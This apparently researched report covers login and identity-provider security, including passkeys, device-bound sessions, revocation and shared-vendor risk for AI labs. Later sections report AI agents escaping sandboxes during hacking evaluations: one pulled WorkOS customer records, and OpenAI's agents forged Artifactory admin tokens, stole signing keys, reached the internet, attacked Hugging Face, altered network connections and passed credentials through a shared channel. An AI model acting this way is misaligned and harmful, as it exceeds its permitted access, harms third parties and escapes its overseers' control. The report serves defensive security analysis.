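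In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes using OpenAI's models to search its systems continuously for weaknesses, including "overly privileged identities, or unintentional trust boundaries". The forum login would have been a good example of either. The approach seems promising for this kind of flaw because a model can check thousands of connections that no employee remembers making, but Brockman's description is too general to show whether it would have caught the forum login.

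### Should labs use ordinary business software?

A more radical criticism is that AI labs should not build on ordinary business software such as Slack and GitHub at all. Such products connect easily with other services by design, so one stolen account can give an attacker access to several services. The products also share components. Hacktron found the forum's image component in Slack and in GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub for large organizations.

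Another argument for private tools is that attackers can't practice on them. Hacktron could install its own copy of Discourse and use Claude to test attacks on it before touching OpenAI's forum. To attack a program that existed only inside OpenAI, the researchers would have had to experiment on the real system, where somebody might have noticed.

Past security incidents at OpenAI give the critics some further support. Fortune (2024) covered a report that a hacker had reached the company's internal systems in an earlier, undisclosed attack. In March 2026, a GitHub process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious update, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). In May, OpenAI disclosed that malware on two employees' devices had stolen a limited number of credentials from some internal code repositories, The Hacker News reported.

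But the two incidents from 2026 began with tampered open-source code, which programmers everywhere build into their own software. A lab that wrote its own chat and code-storage programs would almost certainly use such code too, and no other organization would be looking for flaws in those programs. When Hacktron reported the image flaw, Discourse had a fix ready for all its users within days.

In the Hacktron case, OpenAI's own login system failed. GitHub worked as intended when it accepted a connection that an employee had set up, so the case is a poor argument against GitHub in particular. If OpenAI had replaced GitHub with its own program and connected Codex to it, the researchers could have reached the code in the same way.

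Fredrikson replied to OpenAI's critics that he did not think the company had neglected security, and that if this could happen to OpenAI, it could happen to anyone. That is fair to OpenAI's staff but not very reassuring. A lab's algorithms are worth more to a foreign government than most companies' files, so ordinary care may not be enough.

Trent proposes a narrower change, keeping forum logins entirely separate from the accounts that open ChatGPT, Codex and GitHub. That would have stopped Hacktron at the forum and would cost far less than replacing the company's software. A lab could go further and keep its most valuable algorithms in a repository with no connection to outside services. Its engineers then couldn't use any coding agent that runs outside that repository, which would be a considerable loss at a company that makes coding agents.

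## Controls that limit a stolen login or a breached provider

Calder can decide how its staff log in, how long a login lasts, what administrators and programs may do, and which systems require more than a valid login statement, though it cannot redesign Microsoft's login service. These choices protect against different thefts. For example, a login method that stops a caller who sends staff to a fake login page won't stop a thief who has the provider's signing key.

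On September 15, 2026, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens, issued with CISA. The guidelines again divide the work between providers and customers (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*). The detailed recommendations cited below come from the December 2025 draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (NIST, 2025), which was voluntary unless a contract or government policy required it.

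### How a passkey ties a login to the genuine site

Ines can give away a password or a texted code because she knows it. A passkey has no secret that she ever sees. When she registers one with Entra ID, her device creates a pair of keys for Entra ID's web address, keeps the private key and sends Entra ID the public one. Each login then works like this:

1. Entra ID sends Ines's browser a random number.
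2. The browser passes the number to her device, along with the address of the page she is actually on.
3. The device looks for a key made for that address. If there is one, Ines confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number and the address.
4. Entra ID checks the signature and the address.

A fake page has the wrong address, so the device has no matching key for it. An attacker can forward the random number from the genuine page but cannot change the address that Ines's browser reports. A hardware security key works the same way, but the private key is kept in a small separate device.

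Ines can also log in on a laptop by scanning a code and using a passkey on her phone. In 2025 a security firm described an attack that seemed to get around this method. *Phishers have found a way to downgrade—not bypass—FIDO MFA* explains that the standard requires the phone to be close to the computer that is logging in, so the attack would have failed against a login that followed the standard.

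The best evidence that these methods work is that attackers try to avoid them. In 2023 a text-message campaign told people to remove their hardware keys, and in mid-2025 attackers on Slack told employees not to use FastPass, Okta's phishing-resistant login. Okta has a commercial interest in FastPass, but attackers would have little reason to give such instructions if they could get past it.

Adoption of phishing-resistant login methods is rising, partly because providers have begun to require them. Okta's *Why basic MFA isn't enough to defeat modern phishing* (2026) reports that adoption rose 63% from 2024, though the share of users may still be small. Microsoft started making passkeys the default in Entra ID on September 1, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). On February 1, 2027, it will stop delivering login codes by text message and phone call, and people who use those methods will then have to register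 a passkey before they can log in. Companies that still need texts or calls can pay an outside telecom provider. These dates apply only to Microsoft's public cloud.

Calder also has to choose where the passkeys are stored. Some sync between a person's devices through services such as iCloud Keychain or Google Password Manager, so losing a phone is a small problem. But a work login may then depend on a personal account, and the 2023 Okta breach began with a work password saved to a personal account. Passkeys that never leave one device avoid this, but each employee needs a spare in case the device is lost.

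### Weaker methods, enrollment and recovery

If Ines has a passkey but Entra ID still accepts a code, the caller will ask for the code. Okta calls this a downgrade. Since August 2026 it has observed a fake page that tells employees their hardware key "may need to be re-registered" so that they enter a one-time code instead. Okta's *Threat actors* explains that such tricks work only if the company still allows a weaker method. Calder therefore has to hand out passkeys and also require them in its login rules. Microsoft's new default does only part of this, because Microsoft is not retiring authenticator app prompts, which are also open to deception.

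Callers have also begun to exploit password resets. One group that Okta has followed since June 2026 looks for companies that let employees reset their own passwords, starts a reset, and phones the employee to talk them into approving it, all without a fake page. *What Okta and Microsoft's Approaches Tell Us About the Future* (Painter, 2026) describes how Storm-2949 did the same to get into Entra ID accounts, then removed the victims' login methods and enrolled its own device.

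Painter, who runs a company that sells identity checks, argues that stronger logins push attackers toward account recovery, so companies should verify who the person is at that stage, not just that they have a phone. Okta's strongest recommended setup relies mainly on hardware instead. The employer registers a security key for each employee before their first day, and nobody can add or change a login method without using a phishing-resistant one. With two or more such methods on separate devices, most people who lose one can recover without calling the help desk. The employer has to buy the keys, and employees who lose all their login methods at once will have some difficult days.

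Passkeys don't stop device-code phishing either, but Calder can block device-code logins for everyone who has no need of them.

### Shorter sessions and sessions tied to a device

The simplest protection against a copied session is to make it expire sooner. NIST's draft recommends that access tokens and identity tokens last no more than an hour, and suggests single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Applying the one-hour limit to cookies too would have protected Cloudflare in October 2023, when two days passed before anyone used the stolen session, but it would not have protected BeyondTrust. Very short limits mean more login prompts, and people who see prompts all day approve them with less thought.

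A better approach is to make the session useless on any other computer. Google does this with Device Bound Session Credentials (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*). After a login, Chrome creates a pair of keys in the computer's security chip, which does not release the private key. The website stores the public key and issues a cookie that soon expires. To get the next cookie, Chrome must prove it still has the private key. A thief who copies the current cookie can't renew it, so it works only until it expires.

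This would have made the stolen HAR files much less valuable, since they could not have contained the key in the chip. It has three gaps, though:

- Malware that is still running on Ines's laptop can work through her browser.
- If an attacker relays her login through a fake page, the attacker's computer completes the login, so the session can end up tied to that computer. Google is developing a way to tie new sessions to a key the company already trusts.
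- Each website has to add support. In April 2026 Google was still working on extending the protection from the identity provider's session to the applications behind it, which is the part that matters most for single sign-on.

Chrome made the feature publicly available on Windows in April 2026. On May 28, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that it was on by default on Windows for users of Google Workspace, its office software. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" in protected sessions but give no figure.

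Programs can use proof-of-possession tokens, which apply the same idea to OAuth. The program creates a key pair, and the login service writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the program signs a short note stating the request's address and time. The receiving service refuses the token without a fresh, correctly signed note. This protects a token that leaks into a log or a support file. It helps less if an attacker takes over the server that holds both the token and the key, unless the key is in hardware.

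Calder could also accept sessions only from certain networks. Allowing only its own office IP addresses works well for a nightly job on a fixed server, but not for employees who travel. Looser rules based on country or an address's reputation are easy to evade. Attackers can choose addresses in the victim's own city, and Okta observed one password-guessing attack that used more than 800,000 residential addresses in six hours. Okta advises using blocking by address as a supplement to other controls.

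Device rules have a similar weakness if anyone can register a device. Since February 2026, a group that Microsoft (2026) calls Storm-2945 has used phishing to register devices in victims' Entra ID tenants before collecting their data. A rule that requires a laptop managed by Calder is much stronger than one that accepts any registered device.

### Ending a session everywhere

When Calder discovers a theft, it needs to end the thief's access in every application. NIST's draft requires login services that suspect a compromise to end sessions and notify connected systems. But it also says that revoking every access token for one user can be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible".

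Two draft internet standards address this problem. With a token status list, the login service publishes a list that marks each token as valid or revoked, and applications check it. With global revocation, the login service instructs an application to end all of one user's sessions and tokens. The open Shared Signals Framework is broader and lets services warn each other about events such as a changed password or a lost device.

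All of these depend on the application's maker, and Calder has 200 applications from many makers. A company can reasonably start with email, code and payroll, and require support for such signals in its next contracts. The channel also creates a new risk, because someone who could send false signals could log out the whole company. Slow detection also delays the response, since no signal is sent until a problem is detected.

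### Limits on administrators

Marek, an administrator at Calder, can use one account for email and documents and another only for managing the tenant, preferably from a separate laptop. Someone who steals his everyday session then gets no administrator powers. Keeping the accounts separate is inconvenient, and it doesn't help if Marek records a HAR file while logged in as an administrator, as the support cases in 2023 sometimes required.

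Calder can also split the administrator role. Okta advises companies to assign a dedicated administrator role for its automation tool, Workflows, instead of the most powerful role. On October 27, 2026, Okta announced that companies could limit access by folder, so that one department's stolen secret doesn't give access to another department's automations.

The service can require a second administrator to approve the most dangerous changes. This would probably have stopped the new Google login connection at 1Password and the removal of an administrator's MFA at Cloudflare. It would also slow Calder's response at three in the morning, and a company with only one administrator cannot use it. NIST's draft recommends control by two or more people in a related case, when a provider's staff copy signing keys by hand.

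### Expiry dates for software access

Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials and Microsoft's old test application are good reasons to keep an inventory. Calder would list every service account and OAuth application with its owner, permissions, last use and expiry date, and switch off anything that nobody claims. It would also stop employees from approving new applications themselves, though this would leave administrators with a queue of requests.

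In a more recent case, attackers used a forgotten permission to reach the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites. According to the technology company Pellera (2026), malware infected a device belonging to a vendor's employee in February 2026. The attackers then had access for two months through an OAuth token issued to an AI productivity tool, and neither password resets nor MFA kept them out.

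Such leftovers have also become easier to find. Okta reports that attackers now run AI agents against login systems, in some cases for more than 390 hours, to test for loose permissions and other common mistakes. It had not seen them invent a new kind of attack.

An inventory helps less when attackers steal a secret that a company uses every day, because the company would have correctly marked that connection as necessary. Microsoft (2026) describes campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 in which attackers abused trusted connections from vendors such as Salesloft and Gainsight. The stolen ConnectWise secret also belonged to a working backup service. Calder can limit the damage by giving each vendor connection the narrowest permissions that work and accepting it only from the vendor's known addresses.

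Expiry dates also cause outages. A secret that expires on a Saturday can stop the payroll export, and after a second outage, staff may set the next secret to last ten years. Replacing secrets automatically avoids this but takes work to build.

### A second check that the provider cannot pass

The measures so far depend on Entra ID itself being secure. If someone forges its statements, Calder needs an application to require something that Entra ID cannot issue.

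One option is a device certificate. Calder sets up its own certificate authority, which gives each company laptop a certificate and keeps the matching private key in the laptop's chip. The code repository, or a gateway in front of it, then accepts connections only from laptops that prove they hold such a key. A thief with Microsoft's signing key could forge a perfect statement about Ines, but the connection would be refused because the thief's computer has no certificate.

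Ines could also register a hardware key directly with the repository, which would check the key after accepting the statement from Entra ID. This resists the same forgery, but a thief who later copies the repository's own cookie may still get in. A certificate checked on every connection protects better against copied cookies.

The check has to be independent of Entra ID in practice. If Entra ID decides which laptops count as Calder's, an attacker who controls the tenant can add one. The attacker could also get past the check if an administrator who logs in through Entra ID can issue certificates or remove the hardware-key requirement.

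Customers cannot add such a check to every system. In the Storm-0558 case, the forged tokens went to Microsoft's own mail service, where customers could not put their own gateway in front of every route to a mailbox. An independent check is most useful for systems that the customer controls or where an outside vendor supports it.

A separate key check in all 200 of Calder's applications would be too expensive. Each application would need its own register of keys and its own procedure for people who lose them, and callers could try to deceive the support desks that handle lost keys too. A single gateway is cheaper but becomes another shared point of failure. Calder would do best to reserve the check for a few systems, perhaps its code, backups and payments.

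### Emergency accounts

Calder needs emergency accounts in its most important applications so that someone can still get in if Entra ID fails or an attacker locks out the administrators. These accounts log in directly, without single sign-on, because an account inside Entra ID is no use when Entra ID is unavailable. With a direct login, Marek could configure the repository to stop accepting statements from Entra ID while Microsoft investigates a stolen key.

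Emergency accounts don't prevent a theft and can cause one, because they are powerful, rarely used and exempt from the usual rules, much like the old test account that let the Russian group into Microsoft. Calder should have very few, protect each with a hardware key kept in a safe, and set an alarm for every login. Someone should also test them a few times a year to make sure they still work.

### Logs that the customer keeps

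Logs determine how soon a company discovers an intrusion, though they don't prevent it. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 because it had the relevant log and a rule to detect suspicious activity in it. Calder should send copies of its Entra ID logs and its application logs to storage that its Entra administrators cannot alter. The application logs matter more when the provider is breached.

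Okta advises companies to demand adequate logging from software vendors before they buy. Logging is expensive because it requires storage and, above all, staff. Customers also cannot copy logs that the provider never made, as happened with the Actor token flaw.

### Running one's own identity server

A company can stop using shared providers and run an identity server on its own machines. The server's signing key then works only for the company's own applications. A breach of Okta's support desk or a flaw in Entra ID would not affect those logins, and the company would decide how to check tokens and how long to keep logs.

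An organization that ran its own login server would also take on the provider's work of installing security fixes quickly, watching for intruders at night and keeping the server running, since an outage locks everybody out. NIST's draft calls for hardware-based protection of signing keys in any system where a breach would do moderate or greater harm. Running a server privately does not by itself make it safer. In the SolarWinds campaign, attackers stole signing keys from login servers that victims ran themselves.

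The software can also lag behind. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared NIST's draft with Keycloak, a popular open-source identity server, in January 2026. The draft calls for automatic replacement of signing keys, but for Keycloak this still appeared to be a request in the developers' backlog. A company using Keycloak would have had to replace the keys by hand, as Microsoft once did with its consumer keys, or automate the job itself.

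Thousands of organizations run the same open-source code, so a flaw in it still affects many of them, and no provider can fix it for everyone at once. Calder has a small IT department and would probably be less safe running its own server. Doing so makes more sense for an organization with a strong security team and a few very valuable systems. It could run a separate server for those systems and leave the rest with a provider. But if the staff who manage that server log in through Okta, an attacker who breaches Okta may still be able to reach it.

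### Which controls survive which theft

Most of these controls act before or during a login at the provider. An attacker who has the signing key or can alter the provider's code can skip that login, so those controls fail. An independent check by the application can still block the attacker. Emergency accounts help only with recovery, and the customer's logs help only with detection.

| Control | One user's session | An administrator's session | The provider's support tools | The signing key or login code |
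|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required passkeys or hardware keys | Stop fake pages, not copied cookies | Same | Fail if the tool can reset login methods | Fail |
| Short or device-bound sessions | Limit copied cookies | Same | Limit cookies in support files | Fail |
| Revocation signals | Shorten access | Shorten access | Help once the provider reports the breach | Fail; the attacker can forge a new login |
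| Separate administrator accounts | Keep the theft from spreading | Make the theft less likely | Fail | Fail |
| Approval by a second person | No effect | Blocks the changes it covers | Fails if the tool bypasses approval | Fails |
| Inventory and expiry for software access | Little effect | Help remove what the thief added | Help with cleanup | Fail |
| Independent certificate or hardware key at the application | Certificate blocks use on other computers; hardware key blocks new logins | Protects the application if the administrator cannot change the check | Works | Works where the application enforces it |
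| Emergency accounts | No effect | Restore control | Restore control | Let staff cut off the provider |
| Logs kept by the customer | Detection | Detection | Detection of changes in the tenant | Detection only through the application's logs |
| Own identity server | No effect | No effect | Removes exposure to the provider's support desk | Removes the shared key, but the company must protect its own |

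## How far shared identity vendors concentrate risk for AI labs

If several AI labs use the same identity provider, one breach could expose all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same vendor for customer logins. OpenAI has described using Entra ID for its own staff, while an Anthropic job ad for someone to run its access systems doesn't name a provider. At least in the design OpenAI has published, an attacker with a stolen staff login would still be several steps away from the model weights.

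### Who checks the logins

A lab has one set of logins for its employees, covering email, chat, code and internal tools, and another for customers of products such as ChatGPT or Claude.

OpenAI's staff use single sign-on for outside services, with mandatory MFA at the identity provider, according to security commitments that OpenAI gave customers in late 2024. Employees use YubiKeys, a brand of hardware security key, SecurityBrief reports. The identity provider was Entra ID, at least around late 2024. OpenAI's *Site Reliability Engineer, Enterprise IAM*, a job notice that has since closed, described managing employees' access "primarily using AzureAD", the older name for Entra ID. Entra ID was also the basis for identity on the supercomputers that train OpenAI's models, according to its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). A more recent job notice, *Engineering Manager,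 Identity & Access Platform*, mentions no vendor, so OpenAI may have changed provider since.

After the provider confirms who somebody is, another system decides what that person may open. OpenAI built its own, called AccessManager. Anthropic also has one. *Engineering Manager, Access Management*, a 2026 Anthropic job notice, describes a "policy-based authorization engine" and a platform where employees request access. It lists experience with Google Workspace, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud as useful, which is only a weak hint about who provides Anthropic's logins.

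These systems only partly reduce a lab's dependence on its vendor. AccessManager can deny a researcher access to a file they don't need, but it must first verify who made the request, and it presumably relies on Entra ID for that.

Google DeepMind's parent company sells an identity service, and Meta builds much of its own internal software. Both labs may therefore depend less on outside vendors for staff logins, but this is a guess based on how their parent companies work.

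The overlap is clearer for customers' logins. WorkOS, which helps software makers support their business customers' single sign-on systems, named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as customers in March (WorkOS, 2026). Anthropic tells customers on its help pages that WorkOS handles their single sign-on setup, and StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's supplier list, gives WorkOS the same role. OpenAI's *Sub processor list* includes both WorkOS and Okta, whose Auth0 service authenticates users of OpenAI's API and of ChatGPT's business and education versions. Ory, which makes open-source login software, writes in *Fortifying the Front Line* that OpenAI uses its code too. OpenAI therefore runs its own public login system, but with parts from at least three outside companies.

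Suppose Calder buys ChatGPT Enterprise and Ines uses it for her reports. An attacker who could forge logins at a vendor between Calder and OpenAI might be able to read her conversations and any mailbox she had connected, along with those of users at many other companies. This would not give the attacker an OpenAI employee's access. But the July 2026 forum case suggests that customer and employee access may not always be separate, because employees had linked their public ChatGPT accounts to the company's code.

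### An intruder at WorkOS, October 2026

In late October 2026 an intruder got into a tool used by WorkOS's sales and customer-facing teams, according to the company's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to October 25. On October 30 the intruder retrieved customer records in bulk. WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database that day, traced them to the tool and removed public access to it.

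A week later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the source as a security researcher's AI agent. The researcher had come forward and explained that the agent had escaped its isolated environment during a test of its hacking ability. Bot Mutiny reports that WorkOS listed four security gaps that had let the agent in.

A sales tool normally holds contact and contract details, not session tokens, so the theft looks more like the theft of Okta's contact list than that of its HAR files. The innocent explanation depends on the researcher's account. Even if that account is true, a hostile intruder could have used the same gaps and would have had the same five days.

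### What a staff login opens directly

Like Ines's login at Calder, a lab employee's login opens email, chat and documents, plus code for engineers. These include plans for the next model, results of failed experiments, and the training methods that people familiar with OpenAI's repository called its "algorithmic secrets". Someone who understands the methods and has enough computing power may not need the model's weights.

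A lab can't lock this material away completely, because hundreds of people need it every day. Weights are easier to isolate because they are large files, and most employees can use a model through an internal service without being able to copy it.

### Between the login and the weights

Suppose a thief has taken over the session of Jonas, an invented researcher at a lab with the design that OpenAI described in 2024. The thief wants a copy of an unreleased model and faces these barriers:

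1. The storage that holds the weights is on a private network, so the thief first has to get into the research environment.
2. Jonas needs permission to open that storage, and more than one person has to approve his request. The permission expires after a set time.
3. The research network allows outgoing traffic only to destinations on an approved list, so the thief can't simply send the file to a rented server.
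4. Monitoring may catch any of these steps. OpenAI deliberately withholds the details.

If Jonas has no current permission, the approvers will see his request and may ask why he made it. If he got permission on Monday and the thief arrives on Tuesday, the thief can use it until it expires.

Approval by several people is a much weaker defense against a stolen signing key. If everyone logs in through the same provider, a thief who can forge a login for one employee can also forge one for each approver. OpenAI does not explain in its 2024 post whether approvers need anything that Entra ID cannot issue, such as a key registered directly with AccessManager.

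The limit on outgoing traffic depends less on the identity provider, since it applies no matter who is logged in. It protects model weights especially well because they are so large. A hypothetical one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy out through a connection limited to one megabyte a second. The limit does little to protect algorithms, because a page of notes on a training method could be sent almost instantly.

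Hardware could add another barrier. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* covers proposals from 2024 that included "trusted computing" for AI chips. In such a design, the weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip, so a thief who copied the stored file would also need the key. In a 2025 document for partner governments, OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security" among its protections for deployed models. That phrase could cover anything from security chips in servers to encrypted AI processors.

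Access is harder to manage because labs use several clouds. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, one team builds the access systems that protect weights across Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and it tries to keep the rules consistent. Consistent rules make a forgotten permission less likely, but they may also let one bad rule or stolen administrator session affect all three clouds.

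### How the barriers held in July 2026

The later barriers were tested by accident when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The agents started inside the research network, so they never needed an employee's login.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' isolated environment could not reach the internet directly, but it could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Many of the agents' workloads used the same credential to access it. On June 26, some agents sent Artifactory a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, along with a genuine token for renewing access. Artifactory returned a validly signed administrator token.

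OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July and removed the shared credential from new workloads. The agents found other flaws and were back on the internet by July 8. They later obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens, which let them create tokens of their own. On July 19, agents in a separate test found leftover copies of that key material and used them to regain administrator access.

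That run got much closer to the lab's identity systems. The agents gained access to tokens for the cloud services that manage secrets and identities. Because this access let them change the network, its barriers were of little use against them, and they created connections that might have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

An alert about unusual identity-related requests led to the discovery on July 19, 11 days after the agents had returned to the internet. An earlier alert, on June 27, had led staff to the same group of tests, but they decided not to stop them.

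The agents were looking for answers to a test, so the incident does not show whether they could have taken model weights. Still, OpenAI had described a network closed by default as early as 2024, and the agents got out through a service that the network allowed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold all the time. The company also redesigned its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Brockman says the general aim is to build systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once before a catastrophe. This is the right aim for a lab that relies on an outside identity provider,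 but many research workloads had not yet moved to the stricter setup in August.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out five security levels, a common scale for how well a lab protects its model weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker. A lab at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations.

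The groups behind the phone calls of 2026 fall roughly at level 3, and the theft of Microsoft's signing key probably belongs at level 4 or above. Passkeys and careful administrators might bring a lab's logins up to level 3. But they could not bring the protection of its weights up to level 4 if anyone with the provider's signing key could open the storage, so the lab would also need at least one barrier that still works when its identity provider fails.

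### Five labs and one provider

A made-up example helps separate two meanings of "more risk". In the first case, five labs run separate login systems, each with an independent 4% chance of a breach in any year. In the second, all five use one provider, which has more security staff and only a 1% chance of a breach in any year, but a breach of the provider exposes all five labs.

| Per year | Five separate systems | One shared provider |
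|---|---|---|
| Expected number of labs exposed | 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one lab is exposed | 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all five are exposed | 0.04⁵ = about 1 in 10 million | 1% |

The shared provider reduces the expected number of exposed labs by three quarters, but it makes a year in which all five are exposed about 100,000 times more likely.

Which of these matters more depends on how much harm losing all five labs at once would do. If losing one lab counts as one unit of harm, separate systems lead to an average of 0.2 units a year, and the shared provider leads to an average of 1% of the harm from losing all five at once. The shared provider is therefore worse only if losing all five at once does more than 20 units of harm, four times the total from five separate losses.

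The harm could be that large if an attacker wants to sabotage AI work everywhere at once, but probably not if a spy wants one good model, because stealing from one lab is enough. The spy has an 18% chance of finding at least one lab exposed if the labs use separate systems, and a 1% chance if they share a provider. On these numbers, the risk of weight theft favors sharing.

These numbers understate the risk of both arrangements, though. Separate systems are rarely independent, because they may contain the same open-source code or run in the same cloud. The same attacker may also target several labs. During the INCEPTION campaign, someone registered fake login addresses for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a 0.5% yearly chance of one flaw exposing all five separate systems would make the chance of losing all five half as high as with the shared provider.

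The provider's 1% is just as doubtful. A provider that serves five labs attracts better attackers than any one of them would alone. If that extra attention raised its risk to 4%, the expected number of exposed labs would be 0.2 with or without the shared provider, so the provider's better staffing would not have reduced it.

### Exposure and access

In the example, a breach of the provider counts as exposing every lab. Real breaches have given attackers much less access. In the 2023 breach of Okta's support desk, the attacker took files from 134 of about 18,800 customers, less than 1%, and hijacked sessions at five of them.

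A lab's own odds may be higher than 1 in 3,800, because attackers don't choose victims at random. At least three of the five victims, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, sell products that protect other organizations. An AI lab would also be an attractive target for an attacker who could use only a few sessions before somebody noticed.

The risk also depends on the kind of breach. At Okta, the attacker could use only sessions from customers who had recently sent in a suitable file, and all five labs were unlikely to have done so. An attacker with a stolen signing key doesn't depend on customers sending in files. In the Storm-0558 case, most organizations escaped only because the group chose not to target them.

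An intruder who gets into a lab's tenant still has to pass the barriers around the model weights, but there may be no further barrier to reading email and chat. The intruder is therefore much more likely to get the lab's plans than its weights.

### The case for a central vendor, and against it

OpenAI evidently thinks central logins are safer for most companies. Its *Supplier security measures* requires suppliers to use single sign-on for every interactive login and to enforce MFA at the identity provider. Suppliers must also cut off access for anyone who leaves within one business day, which is much easier when there is a single login to disable.

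Large providers can afford more security staff than most of their customers, and they can fix a flaw for everyone at once, as Microsoft did after Mollema's report. Shared code has a similar advantage. Ory, which gained access to OpenAI's AI tools for security work, points out in a post that any flaw it fixes in its own code also makes OpenAI's logins safer. The post is partly an advertisement, but the point is sound as long as customers install the fixes.

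A shared identity provider is worth more to an attacker than any one lab it serves. If a state would spend $10 million to get into one lab, it could justify spending $50 million to get into a provider that serves five, and more still because the provider also serves ministries, banks and arms makers. The provider's security budget therefore has to grow with the value of everything it gives access to, not just with its number of customers. Microsoft's large security staff did not prevent the theft of its consumer signing key.

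A customer also can't do much to improve a provider's security. A lab that runs its own login server avoids this dependence, but forgotten accounts and weak login methods would be just as dangerous there.

The case for a large provider seems stronger for the ordinary applications that lab employees use than for model weights, because few people need direct access to the weights and a separate check would inconvenience only them.

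### How labs differ from other customers

In most respects, an AI lab is an ordinary customer of identity vendors. Its staff get the same fake calls as staff elsewhere, use the same chat and code services, and also forget old accounts.

The largest difference is that a lab can't undo the theft of model weights. Cloudflare could replace 5,000 credentials after its intrusion, and a bank can reissue cards. Whoever copies a model can run it for as long as they have the hardware, and can remove its safety training. A lab can't undo the theft of algorithms either, although they lose value as other labs discover the same methods.

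Labs also change their systems unusually often. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that research requires rapid changes to infrastructure and sometimes exceptions to its rules, which it offsets with other controls. Such exceptions are a known source of security problems, as with an old test application at Microsoft.

Unlike Calder, labs have the engineers to build their own permission systems, and they may be important enough as customers to get a vendor's attention. A lab could ask for its own signing key or for fuller logs. But a handful of labs among thousands of customers are unlikely to determine how a provider designs its main service.

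### Agents with their own credentials

An AI agent that fixes code or answers support requests needs credentials, like any other program. Unlike the job that copies Calder's sales figures every night, which does the same thing each time, an agent chooses its next step and may use a permission in ways nobody planned. In May Okta (2026) told investors that most large companies would eventually have more agent identities than human ones. Okta would profit from this growth because it sells the service that manages those identities, but the labs are also preparing for it.

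Anthropic calls deciding what access to give its agents "a problem few companies have encountered yet". It wants agents, like its engineers, to have access only to what their work requires. OpenAI wants each agent's permissions to cover specific actions for a limited time. It also wants a record of which agent did what, and no shared credentials.

The Hugging Face incident shows why sharing credentials is dangerous. The agents used their shared Artifactory credential to leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw, and later used this message board to exchange stolen credentials and methods of attack. A shared credential also makes it hard to tell from a log which agent acted, and revoking it stops every agent that uses it.

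Agents are also good at finding other people's credentials. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. A forgotten secret that a human intruder might overlook is unlikely to stay hidden from hundreds of agents that search all day.

Companies that connect AI agents to other applications are also a new kind of shared vendor. In May 2026 Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, reported an incident at Composio, which connected Mintlify's Slack agent to other services. The intruder might have reached users' credentials for those services. Mintlify revoked everything it could and found no sign that its own systems were compromised. Composio does not check who employees are, but a company that holds tokens for many customers' agents attracts attackers for the same reason an identity provider does, because one breach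 can expose many customers.

The breach at Vercel, which began with a token for an AI productivity tool, suggests that one way to limit this risk is for customers to run such tools in their own infrastructure. CX Today's *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* quotes a statement from the tool's maker, Context, that the incident did not affect its enterprise customers because they ran its software this way.

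Identity providers offer central control instead. In June Okta (2026) announced a trial in which companies can use Okta to manage Claude's access to applications such as Asana, Atlassian and Figma. An administrator can set the rules in one place, where previously each employee might have approved a separate connection. For a company like Calder, this would be an improvement over dozens of forgotten tokens, but it would also give Okta some control over what the company's agents can reach.

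Programs can avoid long-lived secrets in a similar way. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains that a program running in Microsoft's cloud can exchange an Entra ID token for a short-lived OpenAI token, and that Codex can do the same. A company using this method no longer has to keep an OpenAI key in a configuration file. But a thief who could forge the right Entra ID token might also be able to exchange it for an OpenAI token, so a breach at Microsoft could spread to the company's AI agents.
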